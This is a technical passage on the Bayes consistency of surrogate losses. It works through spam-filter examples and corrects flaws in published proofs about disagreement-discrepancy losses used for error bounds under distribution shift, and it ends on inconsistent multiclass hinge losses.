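Marchant and colleagues use their Corollary 13 to prove inconsistency. They claim that if $\Delta G(\varepsilon)$ is positive for some positive $\varepsilon$, then there is a convex link $\zeta$, continuous at zero, with $\zeta(0) = \Delta G(0)$. The proof relies on a downward-sloping line that starts at height $\Delta G(0)$ and stays below $\Delta G$. If $\Delta G$ drops abruptly just after zero, no such line exists, and the claim about $\zeta(0)$ is false.

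A filter with three classes provides a counterexample. Suppose the classes have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at some input, and cross-entropy weights 3, 2 and 1. The products of weight and probability are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The best predicted probabilities are proportional to these products, at about 0.353, 0.353 and 0.294, so classes 1 and 2 tie. The decoding map of Marchant and colleagues breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so the decision at the exact minimum is class 1, whose true excess is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. A model that raises the score of class 2 slightly has almost the same surrogate risk, but its decision is class 2 and its true excess is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. The decision cannot be class 3, the right answer, until the surrogate excess reaches about 0.006. Hence $\Delta G$ is 0.3 at a surrogate excess of zero and 0.2 between zero and about 0.006.

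Suppose a link had the value 0.3 at zero and were continuous there. The link would then be above 0.25 for every surrogate excess close enough to zero, so every model that close to the minimum would have a true excess above 0.25. But the models that slightly favour class 2 have a true excess of 0.2, however close they come to the minimum.

The corollary's main use survives, because a simpler link, which does not appear in the paper, always works. Choose any $\varepsilon_0 > 0$ at which $\Delta G(\varepsilon_0)$ is positive and set

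$$\zeta(\varepsilon) = \Delta G(\varepsilon_0)\,\max\big(0,\ 1-\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0\big).$$

This link function is convex and continuous. Up to $\varepsilon_0$, it is at most $\Delta G(\varepsilon_0)$, while $\Delta G$ is at least $\Delta G(\varepsilon_0)$ because $\Delta G$ never increases. Beyond $\varepsilon_0$, the link is zero. The link is therefore nowhere above $\Delta G$, and its value at zero is $\Delta G(\varepsilon_0)$, which is positive. In the three-class example, we can take $\varepsilon_0 = 0.006$ and get a link whose value at zero is 0.2.

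Shrinking $\varepsilon_0$ can only raise the link's value at zero, which approaches the right-hand limit of $\Delta G$ at zero. No continuous link can have a higher value there. If $\Delta G has no jump at zero, this limit equals $\Delta G(0)$, and the corollary is correct as stated. This holds for the disagreement surrogates, since Marchant and colleagues show that $\Delta G$ is constant up to a positive threshold on the inputs they consider. The error therefore affects the general statement about the size of the guaranteed loss but not the conclusion about those surrogates.

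### Restricting the bound to a region

The weighted loss makes the right decision on most messages. If 90 per cent of recipients consider a message spam, the minimum is at $q = 1.8/1.9 \approx 0.947$, the decision is "spam", and $\Delta G(\varepsilon,x)$ is zero for every $\varepsilon$. One such message makes the infimum over all inputs zero. Any link below $\Delta G$ is then zero or negative, so the lower bound is trivial, even though the loss still fails on the 40 per cent message.

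The infimum over inputs does not cause a comparable problem for the upper bound. An input where mistakes are easy to detect has a large calibration function, so it does not lower the infimum. A proof of inconsistency needs only one distribution, so it can take the infimum over a region $A$ that excludes the inputs where the surrogate is right.

Suppose that $A$ has probability $p$ under the data distribution, and let $\zeta$ be a convex function that is nowhere above the $\Delta G$ of the region. Then

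$$R(f)-R^* \ \ge\ p\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid X \in A] \ \ge\ p\,\zeta\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\varphi \mid X \in A]\big) \ \ge\ p\,\zeta\Big(\frac{R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*}{p}\Big).$$

The first inequality drops the true excess outside the region, which is never negative. The second is the lower bound for averages, applied to the distribution of inputs within the region. For the last one, note that $p$ times the average surrogate excess within the region is at most the whole surrogate excess, because the part outside is not negative either. Dividing by $p$ gives an upper limit on the average inside, and $\zeta$ never increases. (A convex function that began to rise would keep rising and eventually overtake $\Delta G$.)

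Suppose the 40 per cent messages make up a tenth of the mail, so $p = 0.1$. As the surrogate excess goes to zero, the guaranteed loss tends to $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, or two additional wrong decisions per hundred messages. At a surrogate excess of 0.0007 it is about 0.01, and from 0.00143 onwards the bound no longer guarantees any loss, because the model can then decide correctly on the entire tenth, with a surrogate excess of 0.0143 on each of those messages.

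The bound with the explicit link can also be proved without Jensen's inequality. Let $m$ be the smallest true excess in the region when the surrogate excess is at most $\varepsilon_0$, and let $E$ be the surrogate excess risk. Since the surrogate excess is non-negative and has average $E$, Markov's inequality implies that inputs where it exceeds $\varepsilon_0$ have a total probability of at most $E/\varepsilon_0$. At least $p - E/\varepsilon_0$ of the region's probability remains, and the true excess is at least $m$ on each of those inputs, so the true excess risk is at least $m(p - E/\varepsilon_0)$ whenever this is positive. Jensen's inequality is still useful when $\Delta G$ falls gradually, because a curved link can then give a better bound than any single choice of $\varepsilon_0$.

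In their theorem on disagreement surrogates, Marchant and colleagues also restrict the bound to a region, and they rescale the data distributions so that each has total probability one there. In one step of the proof, they then claim that the average true excess over all inputs is at least the average over the region, without the factor $p$. For the filter, this step would give a guaranteed loss of 0.2 instead of 0.02, which is false if the model decides correctly on the other nine tenths of the mail. The surrogates are still inconsistent, because $p$ is fixed and positive, so the surrogate excess divided by $p$ still goes to zero and $p$ times a positive number is still positive.

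The region may need trimming. With a weight of 2 on class 1, the minimum has $q > 1/2$ whenever $2\eta > 1-\eta$, so the decision is wrong for every $\eta$ between 1/3 and 1/2. But the infimum over all these inputs is zero. The true excess of the wrong decision is close to zero when $\eta$ is just below 1/2. When $\eta$ is just above 1/3, the best $q is barely above one half, so a tiny increase in the surrogate risk is enough to reach the right decision. If the region contains only messages with $\eta$ between 0.38 and 0.45, the smallest true excess is 0.1, at the upper end, and the smallest threshold is about 0.0071, at the lower end. The link $0.1\max(0, 1-\varepsilon/0.0071)$ then holds throughout the region. Marchant and colleagues cut a small margin $\delta$ off both ends of their region for the same reason.

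Suppose that a distribution gives inputs of this kind positive probability, and that at each of them $\Delta G(\varepsilon,x)$ is positive for some positive $\varepsilon$, which may depend on $x$. Then a suitable region exists. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, let $A_k$ contain the inputs with $\Delta G(1/k, x) \ge 1/k$. These sets grow with $k$ and together include every input of this kind, so at least one of them has positive probability. That set can serve as the region, with the link $\frac{1}{k}\max(0, 1-k\varepsilon)$.

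The lower bound gives the least damage that a well-trained model must do. An inconsistent surrogate can also have an upper limit on the damage, if its calibration function is zero for small true excesses but positive for large ones. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, proved a lower bound on the calibration function of the quadratic surrogate that can be positive even where the surrogate is inconsistent, and used it to measure how inconsistent the surrogate is. For the filter with a weight of 2, a decision near the minimum can be wrong only if $\eta$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, where a wrong decision has a true excess of at most 1/3. So on every distribution, as the surrogate excess of a sequence of models goes to zero, their true excess is at most 1/3 plus a remainder that also goes to zero.

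### The same weights under a different true loss

Whether doubling the weight of spam is a mistake depends on the true loss. Suppose the true loss is 2 for letting spam through and 1 for blocking a wanted message. For the message with a 40 per cent chance of being spam, "not spam" then has an expected loss of $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, and "spam" has an expected loss of 0.6. The weighted cross-entropy leads to the right decision for this message and for every other message.

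*Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for the zero-one loss itself. If mistakes on the two classes are given unequal weights, the resulting loss is not Bayes consistent for the ordinary zero-one loss. Because the weighted loss is still a step function and not a smooth surrogate, the failure comes from the weights alone. With weights of 2 and 1, the cut-off is $\eta = 1/3$, so the step loss already labels the 40 per cent message as spam. Replacing the step with cross-entropy leaves the cut-off unchanged. The theorem also covers resampling, where a designer repeats the rare examples instead of giving them more weight.

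Cortes and colleagues also trained image classifiers on data sets in which some classes were much rarer than others. They thinned the classes in the same way in the training and test data, so ordinary test accuracy matches the zero-one loss. When class sizes fell off gradually and the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, reweighting the classes lowered accuracy from 95.65 to 93.32 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and from 70.05 to 63.35 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Reweighting did worse than plain cross-entropy in all 18 combinations of data set and imbalance that they tested.

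These results agree in direction with the theorem, but the experiment cannot show that inconsistency caused the gap. As the paper notes, reweighting also risks overfitting the rare classes, an error that more data would reduce. Another method in the comparison, the class-balanced loss, also weights the classes, using an estimate of the effective number of examples in each. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of plain cross-entropy's in every setting, perhaps because cross-validation, which the researchers used to tune the methods, selected mild weights.

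Many designers who reweight classes care about the balanced loss, which is the average of each class's error rate. If a third of all mail is spam, a mistake on a spam message counts twice as much in the balanced loss as a mistake on a wanted one, so a weight of 2 on spam is correct. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) analyses another method for this objective, logit adjustment, which adds $\tau$ times the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score during training. The paper shows that logit adjustment is Bayes consistent for the balanced loss only if $\tau = 1$.

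When a third of the mail is spam, the decision under the adjusted loss is "spam" if $\eta/(1-\eta)$ exceeds $(1/2)^\tau$. For $\tau = 1$ this means $\eta > 1/3$, the right cut-off for the balanced loss. For $\tau = 1/2$ the cut-off is about 0.414, so the 40 per cent message is classified as "not spam", which is wrong for the balanced loss but right for the zero-one loss.

The same paper observes that class weights often have little effect when the training data are easy to separate, because a model that fits every label perfectly is optimal whatever the weights are. The training loss of a network large enough to memorise noisy labels can likewise go to zero with or without weights, and the network's prediction on the 40 per cent message may be far from 0.571. The lower bound concerns the surrogate risk over the whole population, where such a network can have a large excess risk.

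### When only some near-optimal outputs are wrong

The lower bound misses some inconsistent surrogates. One is the perceptron loss, $\max(-v,0)$, which fails on the 60 per cent message. Negative scores can approach its minimum at zero, but so can positive scores, which lead to the right decision. So for every positive $\varepsilon$, some score has a surrogate excess of at most $\varepsilon$ and no true excess, and $\Delta G(\varepsilon,x)$ is zero.

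If a score of exactly zero counts as "not spam", as in Bartlett and colleagues, then $\Delta G(0,x)$ is 0.2, because zero is the only minimiser. The function falls immediately from 0.2 to zero, so no link that is continuous at zero can be positive there. Moving the 60 per cent message into its own region does not help, because the problem arises at that input.

The perceptron loss fails because some scores near the surrogate minimum are wrong. For $\Delta G$ to stay positive, all of them would have to be wrong. The table covers both possibilities by giving the limits of the smallest and largest true excess among these scores as the permitted surrogate excess shrinks to zero.

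| Surrogate and input | Smallest true excess near the minimum | Largest true excess near the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 60 per cent message | 0 | 0 |
| Perceptron, 60 per cent message | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy with weight 2 on spam, 40 per cent message | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy with weights 3, 2 and 1, three classes | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A surrogate is inconsistent if the largest true excess stays positive at some input. The calibration condition of Bartlett and colleagues detects this. The lower bound depends on the smallest true excess and is positive only for the two weighted losses.

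A lower bound that is positive and continuous at zero proves that every sequence of models approaching the surrogate minimum fails on the given distribution, but inconsistency requires only one such sequence to fail. Suppose $\Delta G(\varepsilon,x)$ is zero at every input for every positive $\varepsilon$. For each $n$, an unrestricted model can then choose at every input an output whose surrogate and true excesses are both at most $1/n$. (With infinitely many inputs, the choices must also form a measurable function.) Both excess risks of this sequence tend to zero, so no such lower bound can hold for all models, even if other sequences fail and make the surrogate inconsistent.

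For the weighted cross-entropy, the constant prediction $q = 0.571$ on the 40 per cent message is enough to prove inconsistency, without any link function. The lower bound also shows that every model whose surrogate excess on that message is below 0.0143 makes the wrong decision there, whatever its starting point or optimiser.

With the perceptron loss, by contrast, the outcome on the 60 per cent message depends on the path of training. If gradient descent starts from a score of 1 and its steps are too small to cross zero, it approaches the minimum through positive scores, and the decision is always right. If it starts from −1 with equally small steps, it approaches the same minimum through negative scores, and the true excess stays at 0.2.

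## A full case: measuring how far two models can disagree

A company trained its filter on last year's mail and now runs it on this year's, which nobody has labelled. If customers now receive different kinds of messages, the filter may be making more mistakes, and the company cannot count them without labels. But it can train another model, called a critic, to agree with the filter on last year's mail and disagree with it on this year's. The more the critic disagrees on this year's mail while still agreeing on last year's, the more the filter could have worsened without anyone noticing.

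Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, gave this quantity its name. Let $S$ be the source distribution (last year's mail), $T$ the target distribution (this year's) and $h$ the model under evaluation. The disagreement discrepancy of a critic $f$ is

$$d(f) = P_T\big(f(X)\neq h(X)\big) - P_S\big(f(X)\neq h(X)\big).$$

The critic should be trained to maximise $d$, but $d$ counts decisions and so has no useful gradient. Every method in this area therefore trains on a surrogate. Marchant and colleagues developed the lower bound on the true excess to prove that two of these surrogates fail.

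### Bounding errors and detecting harmful shifts

If $y^*$ is the true labelling function, the disagreement between $h$ and $y^*$ is the error rate of $h$. The discrepancy of $y^*$ is then exactly the rise in error from source to target. Nobody can compute it without target labels, but if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \text{critic's discrepancy} + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

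with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of held-out source and target examples. For example, suppose the filter has a 5 per cent error rate on the source, the critic reaches a discrepancy of 0.20, and there are 10,000 examples of each kind. With $\delta = 0.01$ the last term is about 0.034, so the target error is at most 28.4 per cent. If the surrogate leads to a critic with too small a discrepancy, the bound comes out too low, which is the dangerous direction.

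The bound assumes that the true labels are no better at disagreeing with $h$ than the critic is. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is usually reasonable, because nobody chose the true labels to disagree with this particular model. They restrict the critic to linear functions of the model's frozen features or output scores. On eleven image benchmarks, with critics that used the output scores, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9 per cent of cases. For the best of four earlier estimators, none of which was designed as a bound, the figure was 30 per cent. For models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make source and target features hard to tell apart, the new bound held in 75 per cent of cases. Such training keeps the discrepancy of every critic small, whether or not the model's error has risen.

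The same quantity can be used to detect harmful shift. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which trains one group of critics to disagree with $h$ on target samples and another to disagree with it on fresh source samples. The test reports a harmful shift if the first group disagrees with $h$ significantly more often than the second. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron rather than other shift detectors because it needs little tuning and does best with fewer than 100 samples.

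Marchant and colleagues cover both uses with one definition,

$$d_\alpha(f) = \alpha\,P_T\big(f(X)\neq h_2(X)\big) - P_S\big(f(X)\neq h_1(X)\big),$$

where $\alpha > 0$ weights the target. For the error bound, $\alpha = 1$ and both references are the model under evaluation. For Detectron, $h_1$ is the true labelling and $\alpha$ is roughly one over the number of source examples. Ginsberg and colleagues chose this weight so that disagreeing on every target sample is worth less than one extra correct answer on the source.

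### From two distributions to one input

The proofs in binary classification minimised a conditional risk at each input separately. Here there are two averages over different distributions, and a critic that changes its answer at one input changes both. A density ratio puts them on the same footing. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities, or the probabilities when there are finitely many inputs, then for any function $g$

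$$\mathbb{E}_S[g(X)] = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\frac{p_S(X)}{p_T(X)}\,g(X)\right]$$

as long as $p_T$ is positive wherever $p_S$ is. Marchant and colleagues rewrite the source average in this way at inputs with $p_S < p_T$, and elsewhere rewrite the target average as an average over $S$. The ratio then never exceeds one, and each input contributes to only one of the two averages.

When the references give different labels at an input, there is no conflict. The critic can answer $h_1(x)$, which agrees with $h_1$ and disagrees with $h_2$, and the surrogates considered here have their minimum at that answer. When both give the same label $y$, disagreeing with it adds $\alpha p_T(x) - p_S(x)$ to the discrepancy. Let

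$$r(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{\alpha\,p_T(x)}.$$

The best critic disagrees where $r < 1$ and agrees where $r > 1$. At $r = 1$ it makes no difference.

For the error bound, with $\alpha = 1$, an unrestricted critic therefore reaches a discrepancy equal to the sum of $p_T - p_S$ over all inputs where this is positive. That sum is the total variation distance between $S$ and $T$, which does not depend on $h$. If the source contains only photographs and the target only drawings, an unrestricted critic reaches 1 for every model, and the bound is useless. Restricting the critics to linear ones makes the method informative, although Bayes consistency concerns unrestricted critics.

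### Where the two older surrogates switch

Let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be the critic's scores for the $K$ classes, and let $q_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_{j=1}^K e^{s_j}$ be the softmax probability of class $c$. All the surrogates use cross-entropy, $-\ln q_y$, to reward agreement on the source, but they differ in the loss that rewards disagreement on the target.

Reversing the sign of the cross-entropy is an obvious idea, but $\ln q_y$ has no lower limit. A critic can make its average arbitrarily negative by sending $q_y$ to zero on a single target input while it agrees with $h$ on all the others. Rosenfeld and Garg criticised earlier losses for degenerate solutions of this kind and proposed the disagreement logistic loss,

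$$\ln\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}s_c\Big)\Big).$$

It is convex and, after division by $\ln 2$, never below the zero-one loss for disagreement. Ginsberg and colleagues use the disagreement cross-entropy,

$$-\tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}\ln q_c,$$

which they designed to lower the probability of $y$ while spreading the rest evenly over the other classes.

At an input where both references say $y$, dividing the surrogate by $\alpha p_T$ leaves $r$ times the cross-entropy plus the disagreement loss. Both versions are convex and treat the other $K-1$ classes alike, so at the minimum those classes have equal scores. It only remains to find out whether $s_y$ lies above or below them. Start with all $K$ scores equal and raise $s_y$ slightly. The cross-entropy falls at the rate $1 - 1/K$. The disagreement logistic loss rises at the rate $1/2$, and the disagreement cross-entropy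 at the rate $1/K$. The minimum therefore has $y$ on top when

$$r > \frac{K}{2K-2} \quad\text{(logistic)}, \qquad r > \frac{1}{K-1} \quad\text{(cross-entropy)}.$$

These are the switching points that Marchant and colleagues obtain by solving for the minimum. The right one is 1.

| Classes | Switching point, disagreement logistic | Switching point, disagreement cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
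| 3 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.010 |

Between its switching point and 1, each surrogate is minimized by a critic that agrees with $h$ when it should disagree. This interval doesn't exist with two classes, but with many classes the interval for the disagreement cross-entropy covers almost everything below 1. To disagree with $h$, a critic needs only one other class to score higher than $y$, but these losses raise all the other classes together, so each gets a small share.

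### Two kinds of message

Suppose the filter sorts mail into wanted messages, advertising and fraud, and receives only delivery notices and newsletters. Delivery notices rose from 32 per cent of the mail last year to 40 per cent this year, while newsletters fell from 68 to 60 per cent. The filter labels every message as wanted, and $\alpha = 1$.

For delivery notices $r = 0.32/0.40 = 0.8$, and for newsletters $r = 0.68/0.60 \approx 1.13$. The best critic disagrees with the filter on delivery notices and agrees with it on newsletters, for a discrepancy of $0.40 - 0.32 = 0.08$. Since 0.8 is above both switching points for three classes, the critics that minimize the two surrogates both label delivery notices as wanted. The disagreement logistic loss gives probabilities of 0.351 for wanted and 0.325 for each other class, and the disagreement cross-entropy gives 0.444 and 0.278. Both critics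 also agree with the filter on newsletters, so both have a discrepancy of 0.

If every delivery notice is fraud and every newsletter is wanted, the filter's error rate has risen from 32 to 40 per cent. A company that relied on either critic and had enough data to make the sampling term negligible would conclude that the error is at most 32 per cent.

The failure is much more robust to imperfect training with the disagreement cross-entropy than with the disagreement logistic loss. With the cross-entropy, a critic can start to disagree on delivery notices only when its surrogate risk is about 0.014 above the minimum. With the logistic loss, 0.0003 is enough, and few training runs would get that close to the minimum.

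The result depends on how the losses are scaled. Rosenfeld and Garg define their disagreement loss with a factor of $1/\ln 2$ and divide the cross-entropy by $\ln K$, but they dropped the division by $\ln K$ in training. The version that Marchant and colleagues analyse has neither factor. Including both factors moves the switching point for three classes from 0.75 to about 1.19. The critic then disagrees on newsletters as well as delivery notices, and its discrepancy is again $0.08 - 0.08 = 0$. With only the $1/\ln 2$, the switching point is about 1.08, and the critic is right about both kinds of message. This is luck, because the critic would be wrong at any input with $r$ between 1 and 1.08, and no whole number of classes puts this version's switching point at exactly 1.

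### The lower bound as printed

The theorem by which Marchant and colleagues prove inconsistency restricts attention to inputs where both references agree and $r$ lies between the switching point plus $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. It states that the true excess, meaning the best discrepancy minus the critic's, is at least a convex link of the surrogate excess on that region. The link is continuous at zero, where its value is

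$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} + \alpha\delta$$

if the region has positive probability under both distributions.

For the disagreement cross-entropy with three classes and $\delta = 0.2$, the region is $0.7 \le r \le 0.8$, which contains only the delivery notices. The theorem then implies that a critic with no surrogate excess on the region has a true excess of at least $0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45$, but no true excess in this example can be above 0.16. The worst possible critic agrees on delivery notices and disagrees on newsletters, for a discrepancy of $-0.08$. The theorem rescales each distribution to the region, where delivery notices have probability 1 under both and the ratio becomes 1. The surrogate minimum there has probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A critic with these scores classifies delivery notices as wanted, and if it also agrees on newsletters, its true excess is 0.08.

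Part of the overstatement is the slip from the previous section, the missing factor for the region's probability. The printed value also adds two terms that apply to different inputs. The term $\delta/(1-\delta)$ belongs to inputs with $p_S \ge p_T$ and the term $\alpha\delta$ to inputs with $p_S < p_T$. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be these two parts of the region. A correct limit for the guaranteed excess is

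$$S(A_1)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} + T(A_2)\,\alpha\delta,$$

provided that the surrogate excess is also computed with the original probabilities and not the rescaled ones. Here $A_1$ is empty and $A_2$ holds 40 per cent of this year's mail, so the bound is $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, which is exactly the true excess. When $\alpha$ is at most 1, $A_1$ is always empty, because $r < 1$ then implies $p_S < p_T$.

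Another step needs a smaller correction. To show that critics near the minimum all agree, Marchant and colleagues look for the disagreeing critic with the lowest surrogate risk, and argue by symmetry that its scores are all equal. But only one other class needs to score as high as $y$. For delivery notices under the disagreement cross-entropy, the tie with the lowest surrogate risk has probabilities 0.361 for wanted, 0.361 for advertising and 0.278 for fraud, and a tiny change in the scores turns it into a disagreement. This tie raises the surrogate risk by 0.014, as given above, whereas equal scores would raise it by 0.019. The printed thresholds are therefore too high when there are more than two classes, but the correct ones are still positive.

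None of these corrections makes the two surrogates consistent, because the corrected limit is still positive whenever the region has positive probability. The two-message mailbox example proves, without any theorem, that they are inconsistent for three classes.

### The replacement and its free remainder

Marchant and colleagues propose another disagreement loss, $-\ln(1-q_y)$, to go with the cross-entropy. This report calls it the complement loss because it depends only on the total probability of the other classes. They state that it makes the surrogate Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

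On delivery notices the surrogate risk is $-0.32\ln q - 0.40\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of "wanted". The minimum is at $q = 0.32/0.72 \approx 0.444$. The remaining 0.556 can go to advertising and fraud in any proportion without changing the loss. Each of the three rows below gives an exact minimizer.

| Wanted | Advertising | Fraud | Highest class | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
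| 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.056 | Advertising | 0.08 |
| 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.156 | Wanted | 0 |
| 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.278 | Wanted | 0 |

On newsletters every minimum has $q \approx 0.531$, so the critic agrees there in each row. In the last two rows the surrogate excess is zero and the true excess is 0.08. The surrogate is therefore inconsistent for three classes with highest-score decoding, which Marchant and colleagues use throughout. The same construction works for any larger number of classes $K$. The minimum has $q_y = r/(1+r)$, and an even split gives each other class $1/((K-1)(1+r))$, so $q_y$ can be the largest whenever $r$ is between $1/(K-1)$ and 1.

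The older disagreement cross-entropy fails on this same interval, and its only minimum is the one in the last row. The complement loss has that minimum and many others, some of which disagree. The lower bound is therefore trivial here, as with the perceptron loss, and whether the complement loss fails depends on which minimum training reaches. If gradient descent on the three scores starts with all of them equal, advertising and fraud stay tied by symmetry, and training converges to the last row.

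To apply Zhang's upper bound, Marchant and colleagues have to show that a critic with the wrong decision always has a surrogate excess bounded away from zero. Their proof mistakenly treats "$y$ has the highest score" as if it meant $q_y > 1/2$ in Lemma 19. The two are equivalent with two classes, but with three, a probability of 0.444 can be the highest. The argument does hold in the opposite direction, since another class can have the highest score only if $q_y$ is at most one half. The complement loss therefore reliably makes the critic agree where it should, and errors occur only where it should disagree.

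Changing the decoding map repairs the result. The new map decodes to $y$ if $q_y$ is at least one half, and otherwise to the highest-scoring class other than $y$. All three rows of the table then decode to advertising or fraud, with a discrepancy of 0.08.

The proof takes only a few lines when both references are the same model. Pool the two distributions, with weight 1 on the source and $\alpha$ on the target. The surrogate becomes the ordinary logistic loss for guessing which of the two an input came from, with $r/(1+r)$ as the conditional probability of "source". Under the new rule the critic agrees exactly when this guess is "source". The bound for the logistic loss, the square root of twice its excess, applies to the pooled distribution. Since the pooled weights add up to $1+\alpha$ instead of 1, it becomes

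$$\text{true excess} \le \sqrt{2(1+\alpha)\,E},$$

where $E$ is the surrogate excess. For $\alpha = 1$ the right-hand side is $2\sqrt{E}$. In the mailbox, any critic with a surrogate excess below 0.0025 reaches the best discrepancy.

If the references differ at some inputs, the rule should use $h_2$'s label as $y$. If the answer at such an input is wrong, $h_1$'s label has probability at most one half. Checking each possible wrong answer shows that the surrogate excess is at least $\ln 2$ times the true excess, so consistency also holds in the general case.

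The error bound also holds for the disagreement cross-entropy under the same rule, although Ginsberg and colleagues designed that loss for a different purpose. The loss equals the complement loss plus a term that measures how unevenly the other classes share their probability. Because this term does not depend on $q_y$, the surrogate excess is at least that of the complement loss, and the bound carries over. Marchant and colleagues' proof of inconsistency applies to the loss combined with highest-score decoding, not with this rule.

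The errors are in the December 2025 preprint. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2026 conference, and the abstract on the conference site still describes the surrogate as provably consistent. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published correction.

Unlike the older two losses, the complement loss is not convex in the scores when there are more than two classes, because two uneven splits of the remaining scores can both have a lower loss than the even split halfway between them. Convexity was one of Rosenfeld and Garg's requirements for a disagreement loss.

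### Larger discrepancies in the experiments

Marchant and colleagues first repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's error-bound experiments with both the complement loss and the disagreement logistic loss. They tested 130 combinations of a distribution shift and a trained model, from the same eleven image benchmarks. Each critic was a linear layer on the model's frozen output scores. The complement loss gave the higher discrepancy in almost 80 per cent of the combinations. Among models with domain-adversarial training, the true error exceeded the bound 13 times with the disagreement logistic loss and 6 times with the complement loss. For small $\delta$, both bounds failed more often than their stated probability allows.

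In another experiment, an attacker altered target images by changing each colour value by at most 4/255, in a direction meant to make the model wrong while the critic kept agreeing with it. The complement loss produced the highest discrepancy of the three surrogates in 87.5 per cent of cases with no attack, and in all cases when half of the images had been altered. The bounds could still be invalid. In one run on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set with half the images attacked, the true error was 35.7 per cent, but the three bounds were only 15.4, 20.2 and 28.5 per cent, the last from the complement loss.

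A higher discrepancy can make the bound less useful. On CIFAR-100 images with altered contrast and no attack, the model's error was 33.0 per cent. The disagreement cross-entropy gave a valid and informative bound of 48.1 per cent. The complement loss produced a critic with a discrepancy of 0.969 and a bound of 100 per cent. Marchant and colleagues warn against comparing single pairs, because they ran the attack and computed the bound only once for each. Still, the result fits the prediction, based on total variation distance, that a sufficiently capable critic can tell two image collections apart and disagree with any model on one of them.

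For shift detection, they ran Detectron on the UCI heart disease data, using five severity levels as the classes because the losses coincide when there are only two. The critics were gradient-boosted decision trees. In 500 repetitions for each sample size, they measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Target samples | Disagreement cross-entropy | Complement loss |
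|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap at any sample size. With ten patients, that is a substantial improvement for a one-line change to the training objective.

The experiments cannot support Marchant and colleagues' conclusion that consistency translates into statistical power, because every surrogate tested is inconsistent under the decoding map they used. A more likely explanation for the result is that the complement loss does not constrain how a critic distributes the remaining probability. The critic can put all of it on one alternative class, which the older losses penalise. Class scores learned from real data are rarely tied, so training may often end at a minimum where the models disagree, as in the first row of the table, and seldom at one like that in the last row.

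Other differences between the methods could also contribute to the heart disease result. Gradient boosting sets its step sizes from an estimate of the loss's curvature, and the researchers used a smaller estimate for the complement loss on the classes other than $y$, which allows larger steps. Detectron's $\alpha$ is also so small that, with $N$ source examples and five classes, the interval between the switching point and 1 contains only inputs that are between $N$ and $4N$ times as likely under the target as under the source. Population theory predicts a difference between the two losses only on those inputs (at least where the true label and the model's label coincide), and ten target samples approximate the population poorly.

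A more direct test would keep the trained critics and change only the decoding rule, leaving the loss, the optimiser and the data fixed. However, the one-half rule lets a linear critic make decisions that no linear critic can make under highest-score decoding. This alone could make the discrepancies larger under the one-half rule, and the error bounds looser.

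## Inconsistent surrogates in multiclass classification and ranking

The hinge loss is consistent for two classes. It has several natural extensions to three or more classes, and two of the best known are inconsistent.

Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer proposed one of them in 2001. It compares the score of the true class $y$ with the best score among the other classes:

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - s_y + \max_{c\neq y}s_c\Big).$$

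Suppose 40 per cent of recipients consider a message wanted, 30 per cent consider it advertising and 30 per cent consider it fraud. Equal scores cost exactly 1, whatever the label. To see that no other scores cost less, let $p$ be the probability of the top-scoring class and $g$ its lead over the runner-up. The loss is at least $1-g$ if the label is the top class and at least $1+g$ if it is any other class, so the conditional surrogate risk is at least

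$$p(1-g) + (1-p)(1+g) = 1 + (1-2p)g.$$

This is at least 1 whenever $p \le 1/2$, and here no class has a probability above 0.4.

The scores $(0, 1/n, 0)$ have a surrogate risk of $1 + 0.4/n$. As $n$ grows, their surrogate excess tends to zero, but the decision is always "advertising", with a true excess of 0.1. The scores $(1/n, 0, 0)$ have a surrogate risk of $1 + 0.2/n$ and give the right decision. So only some near-optimal scores lead to wrong decisions, as with the perceptron loss.

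If one class has a probability $p$ above one half, giving that class a lead of 1 yields an expected Crammer-Singer loss of $2(1-p)$, which is less than 1. Any output with another class on top has an expected loss of at least 1, so minimizing the loss selects the right class. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2020) cites a 2007 result of Yufeng Liu that the Crammer-Singer loss is consistent only if every input has a class with a probability above one half.

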